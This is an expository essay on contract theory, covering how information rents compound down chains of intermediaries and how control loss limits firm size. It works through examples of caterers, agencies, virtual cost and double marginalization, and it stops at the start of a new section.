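# Information rents in long hierarchies and the limits they set on delegation

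## How private information earns a rent in a single contract

People who do work for others usually know more than their customers about what the work costs. A customer who cannot see the true cost tends to pay more than that, and economists call the excess an information rent. When work is delegated down a long chain of people, each of them may collect a rent. Economists have offered these rents as one explanation for why firms do not grow without limit.

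Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist because they save the costs of using the market, where someone has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. He then asked why one big firm does not carry on all production, and answered that management gets worse as a firm grows. Each further transaction costs more to organise, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to put people and materials, until the open market or another firm can do the next job as cheaply. Economists already called this "diminishing returns to management", but Frank Knight complained in 1921 that the literature often referred to the subject and rarely analysed it. Williamson (2009), in *The limits of firms*, reprinted from his 1985 book, thought that nobody had devised an adequate answer since.

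Williamson also made the puzzle harder by supposing that a large firm absorbs several small ones, and its managers promise to leave each alone except where stepping in would bring a net gain. *Another Cost of Selective Intervention* (Klein, 2006) explains that every unit should then do at least as well as it did on its own, so the firm could go on adding units almost indefinitely. Since firms don't do this, something about large organisations must be costly. Williamson pointed to the difficulty of making such a promise and, in earlier work, to control loss, the fall in output or fidelity when work passes through one more tier. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1995) pointed to private information, and found that its cost grows with the distance between the person who has it and the person who decides.

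The puzzle also arises outside firms, wherever work passes down a chain of contracts, such as from a ministry to an agency to a builder or from one AI agent to another. A single contract between one buyer and one seller is enough to show where the cost comes from.

### A caterer who knows her own costs

The principal is the party who wants the work done and pays for it. An agent works for another party under a contract, and the worker is the agent at the bottom of the chain, who produces the output. In a chain with one link, the worker is the only agent. *Contract Theory* (Carroll, 2021) defines the worker's outside option as the payoff he would receive by declining to deal with the principal at all.

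Suppose a school orders lunches from a caterer. Each lunch costs the caterer either £3 or £4 to make, depending on her kitchen and suppliers. She knows which, but the school knows only that the two costs are equally likely. Her outside option is worth zero, so she accepts any contract that covers her cost.

If the school asks the caterer for her cost and promises to pay it, a £3 caterer will answer £4. If it makes a final offer of £3, it gets no lunches half the time. If it offers a flat £4, either caterer would accept, but a £3 caterer keeps £1 on every lunch. On an order of 200 lunches, her information rent is £200. This rent is a payment above her cost and her outside option, which she gets only because the school cannot tell her from a caterer with higher costs.

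The school can improve on the flat price by offering two packages, 200 lunches for £700 or 100 lunches for £400. A £4 caterer takes the small package, because she breaks even on it and would lose £100 on the large one. A £3 caterer makes £100 on either, which is half her rent under the flat price, and an extra penny on the large package is enough to make her choose it.

That £100 rent is the £1 cost gap multiplied by the 100 lunches in the *small* package, because a £3 caterer could make that much by posing as a £4 caterer. If the school cuts the small package to 50 lunches, it can lower the price of the large one to £650, which reduces the rent to £50. If it withdraws the small package altogether, it pays no rent but gets no lunches when the caterer has high costs.

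So the school has to weigh output against rent. Adding one lunch to the small package costs it £4 if the caterer has high costs, and adds £1 to what it must pay her if she has low costs. If the two are equally likely, the school should treat a lunch from the high-cost caterer as costing £5. It therefore won't buy a lunch from her that it values at £4.50, even though she could make it for £4 and both sides could gain.

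### Virtual cost

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) worked out a general version of this problem, in which a regulator sets prices and subsidies based on the costs a monopolist reports. As in an ordinary purchase, the regulator has to leave the firm with a profit of at least zero and no reason to misreport.

Let the worker's cost per unit be c, somewhere between a lowest value and a highest value c̄. Write F(c) for the probability that the cost is c or less, and f(c) for the density at c, which measures how likely costs right around c are. The contract lists a quantity q(c) and a payment t(c) for every cost that the worker might report. A worker who reports honestly earns a rent of

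U(c) = t(c) − c·q(c).

Suppose that a worker with cost c overstates it by a small amount e. He gets the terms meant for a worker with cost c + e, who would earn U(c + e) on them. He makes each unit for e less than that worker would, so he earns U(c + e) + e·q(c + e). He will report his cost truthfully only if U(c) is at least as large. The same reasoning for a worker with cost c + e who claims cost c shows that U(c) can exceed U(c + e) by at most e·q(c). As e shrinks to zero, the lower and upper bounds on (U(c) − U(c + e))/e both approach q(c), so the rent falls at the rate q(c) as cost rises.

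The principal has no reason to leave anything to a worker with the highest cost, so U(c̄) = 0. Adding up from there gives

U(c) = ∫ q(y) dy, taken from c up to c̄.

In words, a worker's rent is the sum of the quantities the principal would order from every worker whose costs are higher than his. The caterer's £100 was the same kind of sum, but with two possible costs instead of a continuous range.

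What does it cost the principal, then, to order a little more at cost c? She pays c for each extra unit, and she buys it with a likelihood of f(c). She also has to raise the rent of every cheaper type of worker by the same small amount, and those types have a combined probability of F(c). Spread over the units that she actually buys, the extra rent comes to F(c)/f(c) per unit. Adding this to the true cost gives the virtual cost:

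h(c) = c + F(c)/f(c).

At each cost c, the principal does best by choosing the q that maximises her benefit minus h(c)·q. She buys until the benefit of one more unit falls to the virtual cost h(c), whereas the efficient amount is reached when that benefit falls to the true cost c. At the lowest cost, F is zero, so the virtual and true costs are equal and she orders the efficient amount. At every other cost she orders too little. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, describes this as a monopsony distortion, in which a sole buyer purchases less to keep down what she pays. The derivation requires that h(c) never fall as c rises. Otherwise the principal would order more from a higher-cost worker, and workers would no longer report their costs truthfully. Mookherjee notes that many familiar distributions, including the uniform and the exponential, meet this condition.

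In this model the principal sees the output perfectly and at no charge, and only the caterer's cost is hidden. The caterer cannot deliver 90 lunches and bill for 100, or thin the soup. Carroll separates hidden information, where one party knows something relevant that the other does not, from hidden action, where one party does something that the other cannot fully observe. The rent here comes entirely from hidden information, so tasting every lunch would not reduce it, though reading the caterer's accounts might remove it.

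Agents in the standard set-up earn rents because they learn their costs before they sign the contract, as Mookherjee (2006) points out in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, a survey of this literature.

A fair objection is that the formula requires the principal to know the exact odds of every cost the worker might have, even though she doesn't know his actual cost. Guo and Shmaya (2025) return to the Baron and Myerson problem without that assumption and look for a policy that works "fairly well" in all circumstances. Carroll defends such models only as toys for developing concepts, and writes that in practice one can seldom describe a situation in enough detail to compute an optimal contract. On that view, the precise size of F(c)/f(c) deserves little trust, but the direction of the effect is more reliable because it comes from the worker's ability to pass for someone with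 a higher cost.

### One link in numbers

For example, suppose a principal's benefit from q units of output is q − q²/2, so her marginal benefit falls steadily from 1 at q = 0 to zero at q = 1. The worker's unit cost is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and his outside option is zero.

If the principal knows the cost c, she orders q = 1 − c, the quantity at which the marginal benefit, 1 − q, equals c. She pays the worker exactly what the work costs him and keeps a surplus of (1 − c)²/2, which averages 1/6 over all the costs he might have.

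When only the worker knows c, the uniform distribution has F(c) = c and f(c) = 1, so the virtual cost h(c) = 2c is twice the true cost. Setting 1 − q equal to 2c gives q = 1 − 2c, and the principal orders nothing once c exceeds 1/2. On average she gets 1/12, half of what she had before, and the worker gets 1/24 in rent. The remaining 1/24 is lost. Half of this loss comes from smaller orders, and half from turning away workers with costs above 1/2, even though the principal would have valued some of their output above its cost.

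For example, if the principal knew that a worker's cost was 0.2 per unit, she would order 0.8 units and pay him 0.16. Because she doesn't know his cost, she orders 0.6 units, which cost him 0.12 to produce, and pays him 0.21, leaving him a rent of 0.09.

In the contract behind these figures, the principal offers to pay half of whatever the output is worth to her, and the worker picks the quantity. If she offered some other share, s, the worker would produce 1 − c/s (nothing if his cost exceeded s). On average, the principal would keep s(1 − s)/3 and the worker would earn s²/6. At s = 1, output is efficient and the worker receives the entire surplus. Lowering the share from there reduces the total surplus but increases the amount she keeps, until s = 1/2. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, the working-paper version of their article, describe the same bargain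 in general terms: the principal recovers some of the rent by paying the agent less than the full value of his marginal product, but this creates a distortion.

| Arrangement | Output | Principal | Worker | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal knows the cost | 1 − c | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost hidden, principal insists on efficient output | 1 − c | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Cost hidden, principal's best contract | 1 − 2c, and zero above c = 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 |

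### The revelation principle

This analysis assumes that the principal can do no better than ask the worker for the cost and offer terms that make it in the worker's interest to answer honestly. She could instead haggle, hold several rounds of bids, or hire someone to deal with the worker for her. Under certain assumptions, a result called the revelation principle shows that none of these would leave her better off.

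Take any arrangement in which each party does what suits that party best, given what he or she knows. The principal could instead ask everyone directly for their private information and commit to carrying out whatever the original arrangement would have led to. Nobody would then have a reason to lie, because lying would amount to behaving in the original arrangement like someone with different information, which each party could already have done and preferred not to. Honest reports to the principal therefore reproduce the outcome of any such arrangement. According to the public information for the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics, Gibbard formulated the first version of this result in 1973, and several researchers, among them Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, and Myerson, independently extended it in 1979.

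Researchers use the principle to find the best possible outcome, then look for an arrangement that achieves it and is more realistic than having workers report their costs to headquarters. Offering the worker half the benefit is one such arrangement, since he never states his cost and only chooses how much to produce.

For delegation the consequence is severe. If a principal can reproduce the outcome of any chain of contracts by dealing with everybody in it herself, then contracting directly with everyone can never do worse than delegating. In his 2006 survey Mookherjee lists what this depends on:

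- Communication is free, and so are processing the information and writing contracts of any complexity.
- The principal can commit herself at the outset and will not renegotiate later.
- The agents do not collude, which is to say that they make no hidden agreements among themselves to mislead her.

The principal must be able to commit to the contract. Once the worker in the example has reported a cost of 0.2, she knows his cost and would like to break the contract and pay him only 0.12 for the 0.6 units. If he expects that, he will not report 0.2.

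A comparison of delegation with direct contracting also has to include the same people in both cases. A principal may well gain by delegating to a manager who knows more about the worker's costs than she does, but Mookherjee points out that the proper alternative is for the principal to keep that manager as an adviser and contract with everyone herself. By the revelation principle, this is at least as good as delegating.

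In the 1930s, economists debated whether a planned economy could work. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner claimed that a well-designed central plan could reproduce the incentives of a market, and Mookherjee likens the principle to their claim. Friedrich Hayek replied, in effect, that this assumes away the difficulty of getting dispersed knowledge to the centre and using it there. Mookherjee grants that a theory built on these assumptions can never explain why delegation would beat central control. He values it for a narrower purpose. By setting aside the benefits of delegation, it isolates the incentive losses from delegation, compared with having the principal contract with everyone directly.

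## Earlier theories of why hierarchies lose control as they grow

The first formal models of large hierarchies did not include private information. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) started from the limit on how many people one manager can oversee. To employ many more workers, a firm must therefore add a tier of managers, and he argued that some of what the person at the top wants is lost at every tier.

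He took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and arguments along a chain by word of mouth. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some conclusions were reversed, although the participants often believed they had passed on everything important. When eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's sketch, the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Virtually all later experiments of this kind agree with Bartlett's, according to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015).

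Distorted communication contributes to control loss in a firm. The person at the top gets a distorted picture of the shop floor, and the shop floor gets a distorted version of her instructions. Williamson added another cause, which is that an executive who takes on more units must know less about each. Theories of information processing treat this limit in more detail.

He stressed that control loss would occur even if every subordinate shared the boss's goals, which makes it different from an information rent. An honest caterer would have earned no rent from the school, but she could still have misheard 200 lunches as 100. Unlike a rent, a garbled order need not benefit anyone. The two can occur together, since a principal who orders less to save on rent also gets less output.

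### The best number of tiers

In the simplest version of Williamson's model, the firm is a pyramid with n tiers. The owner is alone at the top, every manager oversees s people, and only the s^(n−1) workers at the bottom produce anything. At each link, a fraction ā of the superior's intentions gets through, where ā is less than 1. If ā is 0.9, for example, 81% gets through two links and 73% gets through three. Total output is

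(ās)^(n−1).

Each worker earns a wage of w₀, and pay rises by a factor β with every tier above. Output sells at a price P per unit, after subtracting the cost of materials. Mookherjee gives the number of tiers that maximises profit as

n* = 1 + (1/log ā)·[log(w₀/P) + log(s/(s − β)) + log(log s/log(ās))].

This is the firm's efficient depth, beyond which another tier costs the owner more than it adds. Since ā is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so lowering the sum in the brackets increases this depth.

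The term log(w₀/P) compares a worker's wage with the price of a unit of output, and cheap labour supports more tiers. The term log(s/(s − β)) accounts for managers' pay, since the total payroll in a tall pyramid is about s/(s − β) times the workers' wages. With only these two terms in the brackets, the formula would give the depth at which the firm breaks even. The remaining term, log(log s/log(ās)), reduces the depth to the level that maximizes profit, because another tier multiplies the payroll by about s but output by only ās.

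Suppose each manager oversees five people, pay rises by half with each tier, and a worker's wage is half the price of a unit of output. The formula then gives about 3.55 tiers if 90% of intentions get through each link, and about 6.9 if 95% do. A firm can't have a fraction of a tier, so the table shows the profit for whole numbers of tiers, with P equal to 1.

| Tiers | Workers | Profit at ā = 0.90 | Profit at ā = 0.95 |
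|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 125 | 2.6 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 625 | −35 | 64 |
| 6 | 3,125 | −385 | 188 |
| 7 | 15,625 | −2,855 | 328 |
| 8 | 78,125 | −18,433 | −1,242 |

If each link retains 90%, the best firm has three tiers and 25 workers. If each retains 95%, it has seven tiers and 15,625 workers. Halving the loss at each link therefore roughly doubles the depth but makes the workforce 625 times larger. Predicting a real firm's size with the formula would require knowing ā very precisely.

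The model also does not explain what determines ā. Williamson cites the psychology experiments as motivation, then assumes that ā is a fixed number below 1. The limit on size follows from that assumption. As ā approaches 1, the efficient depth goes to infinity. Mookherjee makes this criticism of both ā and β, but he credits the model with testable predictions because it ties firm size to wages, prices and technology.

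In an extended version, Williamson let ā depend on the span s. A manager with fewer subordinates can give each of them more time, but the firm then needs more tiers. A hundred workers need three tiers if each manager can oversee ten people, and four if each can oversee only five. Using the formula ā = exp(−ks²), where k is a constant, he found that larger firms have more tiers and narrower spans. Mookherjee thinks this result probably depends on the formula.

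Economists have also disagreed about whether errors must build up in this way. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that a firm with effective monitoring could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can never be more faithful than the original. That seems right for a chain where each person hears only from the next, but real organisations have other channels. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* derives control loss from a theory of how people in a network influence one another, and finds that ties between colleagues on the same tier can limit it.

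Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn isolated the effect of imperfect communication by simulating a single link between a boss and a completely honest subordinate over 100 rounds of decisions. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. In an earlier version, the quality of the subordinate's answers fell in proportion to the quality of the boss's questions, and control fluctuated but did not collapse. They considered this unrealistic and raised the relationship to the power of 1.2, citing evidence that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. The collapse therefore depends heavily on their choice of exponent.

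### Supervising the supervisors

In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), Calvo and Wellisz tried to derive control loss from people's incentives. In their model everyone dislikes work, and a person's effort is the fraction of the week he works. A supervisor divides her time equally among her subordinates, and the less time she has for each, the less likely she is to find out how much he worked. If she finds out that he worked 80% of the week, he gets 80% of the full wage; otherwise he gets all of it. People therefore work less as the chance of a check falls.

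An owner who does all the supervision herself has less time to check each worker as she hires more, and eventually they do so little that the firm loses money. To grow further she needs supervisors, but they will slack off too unless someone checks on them. Calvo and Wellisz proved that effort need not deteriorate from tier to tier, at least if supervisors report honestly and don't collude with the people they watch. If effort did deteriorate this way, that would explain Williamson's ā.

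Their proof, which Mookherjee outlines, copies the owner's arrangement with her workers at every tier. Suppose an owner who supervises alone does best with ten workers, who each work 80% of the week. A full week's work produces £1,000, so each worker produces £800. Their pay averages £600, which leaves the owner £200 per worker, or £2,000 in all. She would have made £1,000 by doing the production work herself.

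Now she makes those ten people supervisors, with the same pay and the same chance of a check. Their incentives haven't changed, so they still work 80% of the week, and each can supervise eight workers as closely as the owner supervised her ten. The 80 new workers face the same incentives, and each produces £800. Output is worth £64,000, the 90 people earn £54,000 in total, and the owner's profit rises to £10,000. If she adds another tier in the same way, she has 640 workers and a profit of £74,000.

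The owner can keep adding tiers indefinitely. Workers at the bottom work 80% of the week however many tiers are above them, whereas in Williamson's model the loss would apply again at every link. There is never more than one supervisor for every seven workers. The proof requires only that the owner makes more by supervising workers than by doing the production work alone. If she does, her profit grows without limit as she adds tiers.

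The argument depends on workers not knowing when to expect a check. Calvo and Wellisz also considered workers who know when someone is watching and work only then. To keep two such workers busy for half the week each, a supervisor has to watch for the whole week. Someone else has to watch the supervisor for the whole week, and so on up the chain until the owner has no time left. Adding tiers doesn't save her any time, so the firm has a maximum size. If some of the checks are random, a supervisor can keep several people working in the time it took to watch one, and the limit disappears.

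Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn hold that Camacho and White (1981) refuted the result mathematically in *A Note on Loss of Control*. Mookherjee accepts the result and describes two later models in which it survives under reasonable conditions. In Datta's model, the owner judges supervisors by the output of the workers under them. In Tsumagari's, neighbouring supervisors check each other's reports, and the firm can grow sideways instead of upwards. The survey *On Control Losses in Hierarchies* (1996) likewise observes that a growing firm may easily show no loss of control in models where managers only supervise.

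People in these hierarchies can still earn rents. Holmstrom and Tirole (1987), in *The Theory of the Firm*, simplify the model so that an employee either works or shirks. Effort costs him g, and his supervisor checks on him with probability p. If she catches him shirking, the worst she can do is pay him nothing, because limited liability prevents his payoff from falling below zero in any outcome. He will work only if his wage is at least g/p, which leaves him a rent of g(1 − p)/p. For example, an employee whose effort costs him £100 and who faces a one-in-three chance of a check must earn £300, of which £200 is rent.

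Unlike the caterer's rent, this one comes from hidden action, and people on every tier below the top collect it. Suppose that each worker produces £600 with effort that costs him £100, and that a supervisor with three subordinates checks each of them with probability 1/3. She has to pay them £300 each, which leaves her with £900. A boss with four such supervisors checks each with probability 1/4, so he has to pay them £400 each and keeps £2,000 of their combined £3,600. Every further tier adds more profit than the last, even after the rents are paid. If a worker produced less than £400, four times the cost of his effort, it would be better for everyone to work alone.

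The most profitable size is therefore either one person or infinitely many. Holmstrom and Tirole call this result "not very satisfactory" and say it is very sensitive to how supervision works. Their version does explain why pay rises toward the top of the firm, which Williamson had to assume. Spans are wider near the top, so people there face fewer checks and must earn more, even though every job is equally hard. More important for the limits of delegation, a rent on every tier is not enough to stop a hierarchy from growing.

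### Effort that multiplies up the chain

Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, recovered a limit by changing how managers affect output. For Calvo and Wellisz, a supervisor's effort matters only because it keeps his subordinates at work. Qian multiplies together the efforts of everyone in the chain, so that a firm with M workers has a revenue of

P · M · a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ,

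where aᵢ is the effort of each person on tier i. If everyone in a chain of six tiers works at 90%, each worker yields only 53% of what he could. With twelve tiers he yields 28%. Under the earlier model he would have yielded 90% in both cases.

Whether this limits the firm's size depends on which levels of effort people can choose. If they can only work fully or not at all, the owner needs full effort from everyone, the product of the efforts is 1, and the firm can again grow without limit. Qian also considers people who can choose any amount of effort, where the burden of working rises without bound as they approach full effort. Everyone then stops short of full effort. As the chain lengthens, the product shrinks towards zero and eventually revenue does too, so the firm has a largest profitable size.

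Qian's model determines effort, pay, spans of control and the number of tiers together. Qian finds that pay and effort both decrease from the top of the firm to the bottom. If a firm expands without better technology, its workers exert less effort and earn less, while its top managers exert more effort and earn more.

Mookherjee objects that the loss is still unexplained. A supervisor's effort already affects output through the people he watches, and nothing in Qian's model explains why it should also scale down everything they produce. One possible defense is that managers also plan and coordinate, and a bad plan can waste the work of everyone below. Mookherjee allows that managers may do other things, but the model does not include those tasks. Incentives explain why each manager falls a little short of full effort, but the multiplication that turns those small shortfalls into a limit on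 the firm is an assumption about production.

These theories did not explain, in terms of incentives, why the loss should grow with depth. Calvo and Wellisz could use the same contract at every tier because nothing at one link made work more expensive at the next, so a supervisor cost the owner the same whether he watched workers or other supervisors. For incentives to limit depth, the links must be connected so that a payment at the bottom of the chain raises costs further up. McAfee and McMillan found such a connection in private information.

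## How rents compound when every tier holds private information

Suppose the school stops dealing directly with its caterer and hires an agency to arrange the lunches. The agency is an intermediary, a party that contracts with both the tier above and the tier below. It does no cooking and knows no more than the school about the caterer's costs, which are equally likely to be £3 or £4 a lunch.

When the school dealt with the caterer directly, it offered her £700 for 200 lunches or £400 for 100. If the school offers the agency the same terms, the agency can pass both packages on to her and break even. But it earns more by dropping the small package and offering her £600 for 200 lunches. If her costs are low, she accepts and the agency keeps £100. If they are high, she refuses and the school gets no lunches.

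To get lunches from a high-cost caterer as well, the school must pay the agency at least £800 for 200 lunches and £500 for 100. The agency then makes £100 by offering the caterer both packages at the old prices. If it offered only the large package, for £600, it would make £200 half the time, which also averages £100, so a few extra pence are enough to make it offer both. The caterer's costs and rent have not changed, but the school now pays £100 more whichever package she takes. If a second agency stands between the school and the first, the prices rise to £1,000 and £700, and the new agency earns £200.

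Each added agency also gives the school more reason to go without a high-cost caterer's lunches. When the school deals with her directly, it should treat each lunch as costing £5. With one agency in between, the figure is £7, and with two it is £11, although she still makes a lunch for £4. The excess over £3, the lowest cost she could have, doubles at every link. A school that valued her lunches at £6 would buy them directly, but not through an agency.

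### Where the intermediary's private information comes from

The agency had no private information when it signed with the school. It later learned the caterer's costs from the package she chose, but the school never speaks to her.

McAfee and McMillan studied such a chain, which Mookherjee describes as having one worker with a private cost and an intermediary who starts out no better informed than the principal. The principal contracts only with the intermediary, who contracts with the worker, and the worker cannot communicate with the principal. The intermediary therefore learns what he must pay for the work, and he can earn a rent on that knowledge just as the worker earns one on knowing his own cost.

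They also assume that the intermediary has limited liability. Without it, the school could charge the agency £100 for the job before anyone spoke to the caterer. The agency would agree, since it expects to earn £100, and would still want to pass on both packages after paying, so the school would recover its money. But an agency that paid the fee and then delivered nothing would lose £100, which limited liability forbids. In his 2009 survey, Mookherjee calls this McAfee and McMillan's central point.

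Other assumptions lead to a similar result. In *On some agency costs of intermediated contracting*, Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2001) study an intermediary who produces nothing and a principal who does not control the intermediary's contract with the worker. According to Mookherjee, instead of assuming limited liability, they assume that the intermediary dislikes risk and so would want compensation for paying in advance for an uncertain profit. They find that the intermediary's rent rises with the worker's rent, but at a decreasing rate.

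McAfee and McMillan stress that production in these chains is inefficient even though everyone behaves rationally. Nobody makes a mistake or mishears an order. An owner can't use the same contract at every tier, as she could in Calvo and Wellisz's model, because what she buys at the upper link already includes the distortion from the lower one.

### Applying the virtual cost formula again

The compounding follows from the formula for a single link. If a unit costs the worker c, the buyer does best to treat it as costing h(c) = c + F(c)/f(c), the virtual cost.

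When an intermediary does the buying, h(c) is what a unit costs him, averaged over the rents he has to pay. The principal is then buying from someone with a private unit cost of h(c), so she can apply the same formula to him. For this she needs the distribution of his costs. As long as h rises with c, the probability that his cost is h(c) or less is still F(c). But the density changes, because h spreads the costs out. If h rises by 2p whenever c rises by 1p, costs that lay a penny apart now lie twopence apart, and the density halves. In general it falls from f(c) to f(c)/h′(c), where h′(c) is the rate at which h rises. The principal's virtual cost is therefore

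h₂(c) = h(c) + h′(c)·F(c)/f(c).

Adding another tier means applying the formula again, with h₂(c) as the supplier's cost. The calculation assumes that an intermediary can always deliver nothing and owe nothing, as limited liability guarantees.

One family of distributions makes the pattern easy to see. Let costs run from 0 to 1 with F(c) = c^a, where a is a positive number. Then F(c)/f(c) is c/a, and each link multiplies the cost by 1 + 1/a. After n links the virtual cost is

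hₙ(c) = (1 + 1/a)ⁿ · c.

If a is 1, all costs are equally likely and the virtual cost doubles at each link. After ten links it is 1,024 times the true cost. If a is 9, about 87% of costs are above 0.8, near the top of the range, so a worker has less room to overstate their cost. Each link then multiplies the cost by only 1.11, and ten links multiply it by about 2.9.

Knowing the worker's costs to within a narrower range reduces the amount that doubles at each link, but a long enough chain makes up for that reduction. Suppose the school knows that a lunch costs between £3.00 and £3.10, with every cost in between equally likely. If a caterer's cost is £3.05, each link doubles only the 5p above the minimum. Her virtual cost is still £9.40 after seven links, up from £3.40 after three.

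### The example with one and two intermediaries

In the single-link example, q units are worth q − q²/2 to the principal, and the worker's cost is uniform between 0 and 1. The principal does best by paying him half of what the output is worth to her.

An intermediary faces the same kind of problem and also passes on half of what he receives. The worker then gets a quarter of the value of his output and produces 1 − 4c units instead of 1 − 2c. A second intermediary reduces the worker's share to an eighth and his output to 1 − 8c.

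A worker whose cost is 0.2 per unit makes 0.6 units under a direct contract and earns a rent of 0.09. With one intermediary, he makes 0.2 units, which are worth 0.18 to the principal. She pays 0.09 to the intermediary, who pays the worker 0.045. The work costs the worker 0.04, so his rent is 0.005. With two intermediaries, he makes nothing, even though the principal values the first units at nearly five times his cost.

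Averaged over the worker's possible costs, the principal earns 1/12 from a direct contract, 1/24 with one intermediary and 1/48 with two. The total surplus, the sum of everyone's earnings, falls from 1/8 to 7/96 to 15/384. The table gives all amounts in 384ths. If the principal knew the worker's cost and dealt with him directly, the surplus would be 64/384.

| Arrangement | Chance of any output | Principal | Intermediaries, top first | Worker | Lost |
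|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | 1/2 | 32 | none | 16 | 16 |
| One intermediary | 1/4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 36 |
| Two intermediaries | 1/8 | 8 | 4, 2 | 1 | 49 |

Adding the first intermediary reduces the principal's payoff by 16 and the worker's rent by 12. He collects only 8 of those 28, and the other 20 are lost because less work gets done. The intermediaries' earnings therefore greatly understate the losses they cause. The combined rents of the worker and the intermediaries fall from 16 to 12 with one intermediary and to 7 with two, but their share of the surplus rises from a third to 43% and then 47%, approaching a half in longer chains.

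Most of the loss comes from trades that never happen, a familiar result when one side sets the price and the other has private information. Glode and Opp call it standard in models of asset trading, where the buyer or seller who knows the asset's value sometimes turns down a deal that would have benefited both.

Intermediaries nearer the top earn more, even though they all do the same job and none produces anything, because each takes half of what reaches him and more money reaches those near the top.

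The principal could try to offset the intermediary's cut in output by paying him more. To get the 1 − 2c units that a direct contract would produce, she would have to give him the full value of the output. He would then earn 1/12 on average, the same as she would have earned by contracting directly. If she could sell him the position for 1/12 in advance, she would be no worse off than under a direct contract. But he would lose money whenever the worker's cost turned out to be above about 0.41, which would happen 59% of the time.

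The example halves the principal's earnings at every link because its costs are uniform. If a were 9, the virtual cost would rise by only 11% per link, but each intermediary would reduce her earnings by 61%. The worker's cost would most likely lie just below 1, the most that the principal would pay for any unit, so a small increase would often push it above that limit. If she valued the first unit at 2 instead, so that her marginal benefit was 2 − q, the first intermediary would reduce her earnings by only about a fifth. The loss from adding a link therefore depends on the margin between what the work is worth and what it costs, as well as on how much the worker knows.

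### Demand elasticity and fixed orders

In the 1990 version of their article, McAfee and McMillan found that how inefficient a hierarchy is depends on its length and on the elasticity of demand. Elasticity is the percentage by which a buyer cuts her order when the price rises by one per cent, and the formula for virtual cost shows why it matters.

Suppose again that the worker's costs are uniformly distributed, so that each link doubles the virtual cost. If the elasticity is 2, each doubling cuts the order to a quarter of its previous size. At any given cost, a direct contract yields a quarter of the efficient output, and a chain with two intermediaries, which has three links, yields 1/64 of it.

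If the elasticity is only 1/2, each doubling cuts the order to 71% of what it was, and the principal spends more. A principal who would spend £100 on average if she knew the costs spends £141 under a direct contract, £200 with one intermediary and £283 with two. With two intermediaries, she gets 35% of the efficient output, and about £247 of her spending goes to rents. So total rents do not always shrink as a chain grows. A long chain mostly destroys trade if the principal can easily do without the work, but mostly moves money from her to the people below her if she can't.

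Suppose the principal cannot vary her order, because the law requires the school to provide 200 lunches a day, and the agency must deliver them whatever they cost. The agency has to offer the caterer £800, because anything less might leave it without lunches. The school pays the agency £800, so the agency earns no rent. A low-cost caterer still earns her £200 rent, but she would have earned the same by dealing directly with the school. The agency adds no distortion, and because it never makes a loss, limited liability has no effect.

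The result depends on the agency being bound to deliver. If it could fail to deliver and lose only its fee, it would offer the caterer £600 and keep £200 half the time. The school would have to pay £1,000 before the agency preferred to buy the lunches for certain. An intermediary's rent therefore comes from his ability to let a deal fall through as well as from what he knows. A contract that fixes the quantity helps only if someone can enforce it against a party with little to lose.

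### Intermediaries with costs of their own

Many intermediaries also do some of the work. A caterer hired by a school may buy her bread from a baker, and each privately knows their own costs. Mookherjee explains that if the caterer can talk to the baker before she signs with the school, she earns a rent on what she learns about his costs as well as on her own. Mookherjee calls this a cascading of information rents.

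For example, let each lunch need one loaf, and let the caterer's cost c₁ and the baker's cost c₂ each be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The caterer treats a loaf as costing 2c₂, its virtual cost, so a lunch costs her c₁ + 2c₂ in all. Write s for this sum. When s is no more than 1, the probability that her total is s or less is s²/4. The formula then adds s/2, and the school's virtual cost is

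1.5c₁ + 3c₂.

If the school contracted with both directly, the figure would be 2c₁ + 2c₂. Buying through the caterer gives the baker's costs more weight and the caterer's own costs less. With the benefit function from the earlier example, the school earns 1/108 on average through the caterer and 1/96 directly, a loss of a ninth. An intermediary who produced nothing would halve the principal's earnings. The loss is smaller with the caterer because she would earn a rent on her own work under either arrangement. Both costs are also seldom very low at once, so she has less to gain by exaggerating the total.

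A caterer who can bake the bread herself compares her own baking cost with the virtual cost of the baker's loaf. If his cost is uniformly distributed from zero, the virtual cost is double the actual one. She therefore treats a loaf he can make for 20p as costing 40p, and bakes it herself if she can do so for 30p. If both their costs come from that same distribution, a quarter of the time she will bake bread that he could have made more cheaply. Mookherjee describes this as too little outsourcing, and notes that the caterer gives herself a larger share of the production than either the baker or the school would like.

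### Successive monopolies

Economists knew of a similar problem in markets for goods long before they applied it to hierarchies. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and customers buy 1 − p units at a price of p. A monopolist who sells to them directly charges 1/2 and earns 1/4. If she has to sell through a shop that is also a monopoly, she charges the shop 1/2 and the shop charges customers 3/4. Sales fall by half, she earns 1/8, and the shop earns 1/16. Customers pay more, and the two firms together earn less than she did by selling directly.

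This is double marginalization, which Mookherjee describes as the main argument in the industrial literature for merging a supplier with its customer. He calls the version in contracting hierarchies "double marginalization of rents." The parties in a hierarchy are buyers, so each pays the tier below too little instead of charging too much.

In the simple shop example, everyone knows the costs, and the problem arises because the manufacturer charges a single price per unit. She could solve it by selling at cost and taking her profit as a flat fee. In a contracting chain, the distortion remains even if the parties use complicated contracts, because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Merging the intermediary into the principal's firm would not remove the distortion unless it also let the principal hear from the worker directly, because an employee can withhold whatever doesn't suit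 him, much as an outside agency can.

### Whether a long hierarchy can survive competition

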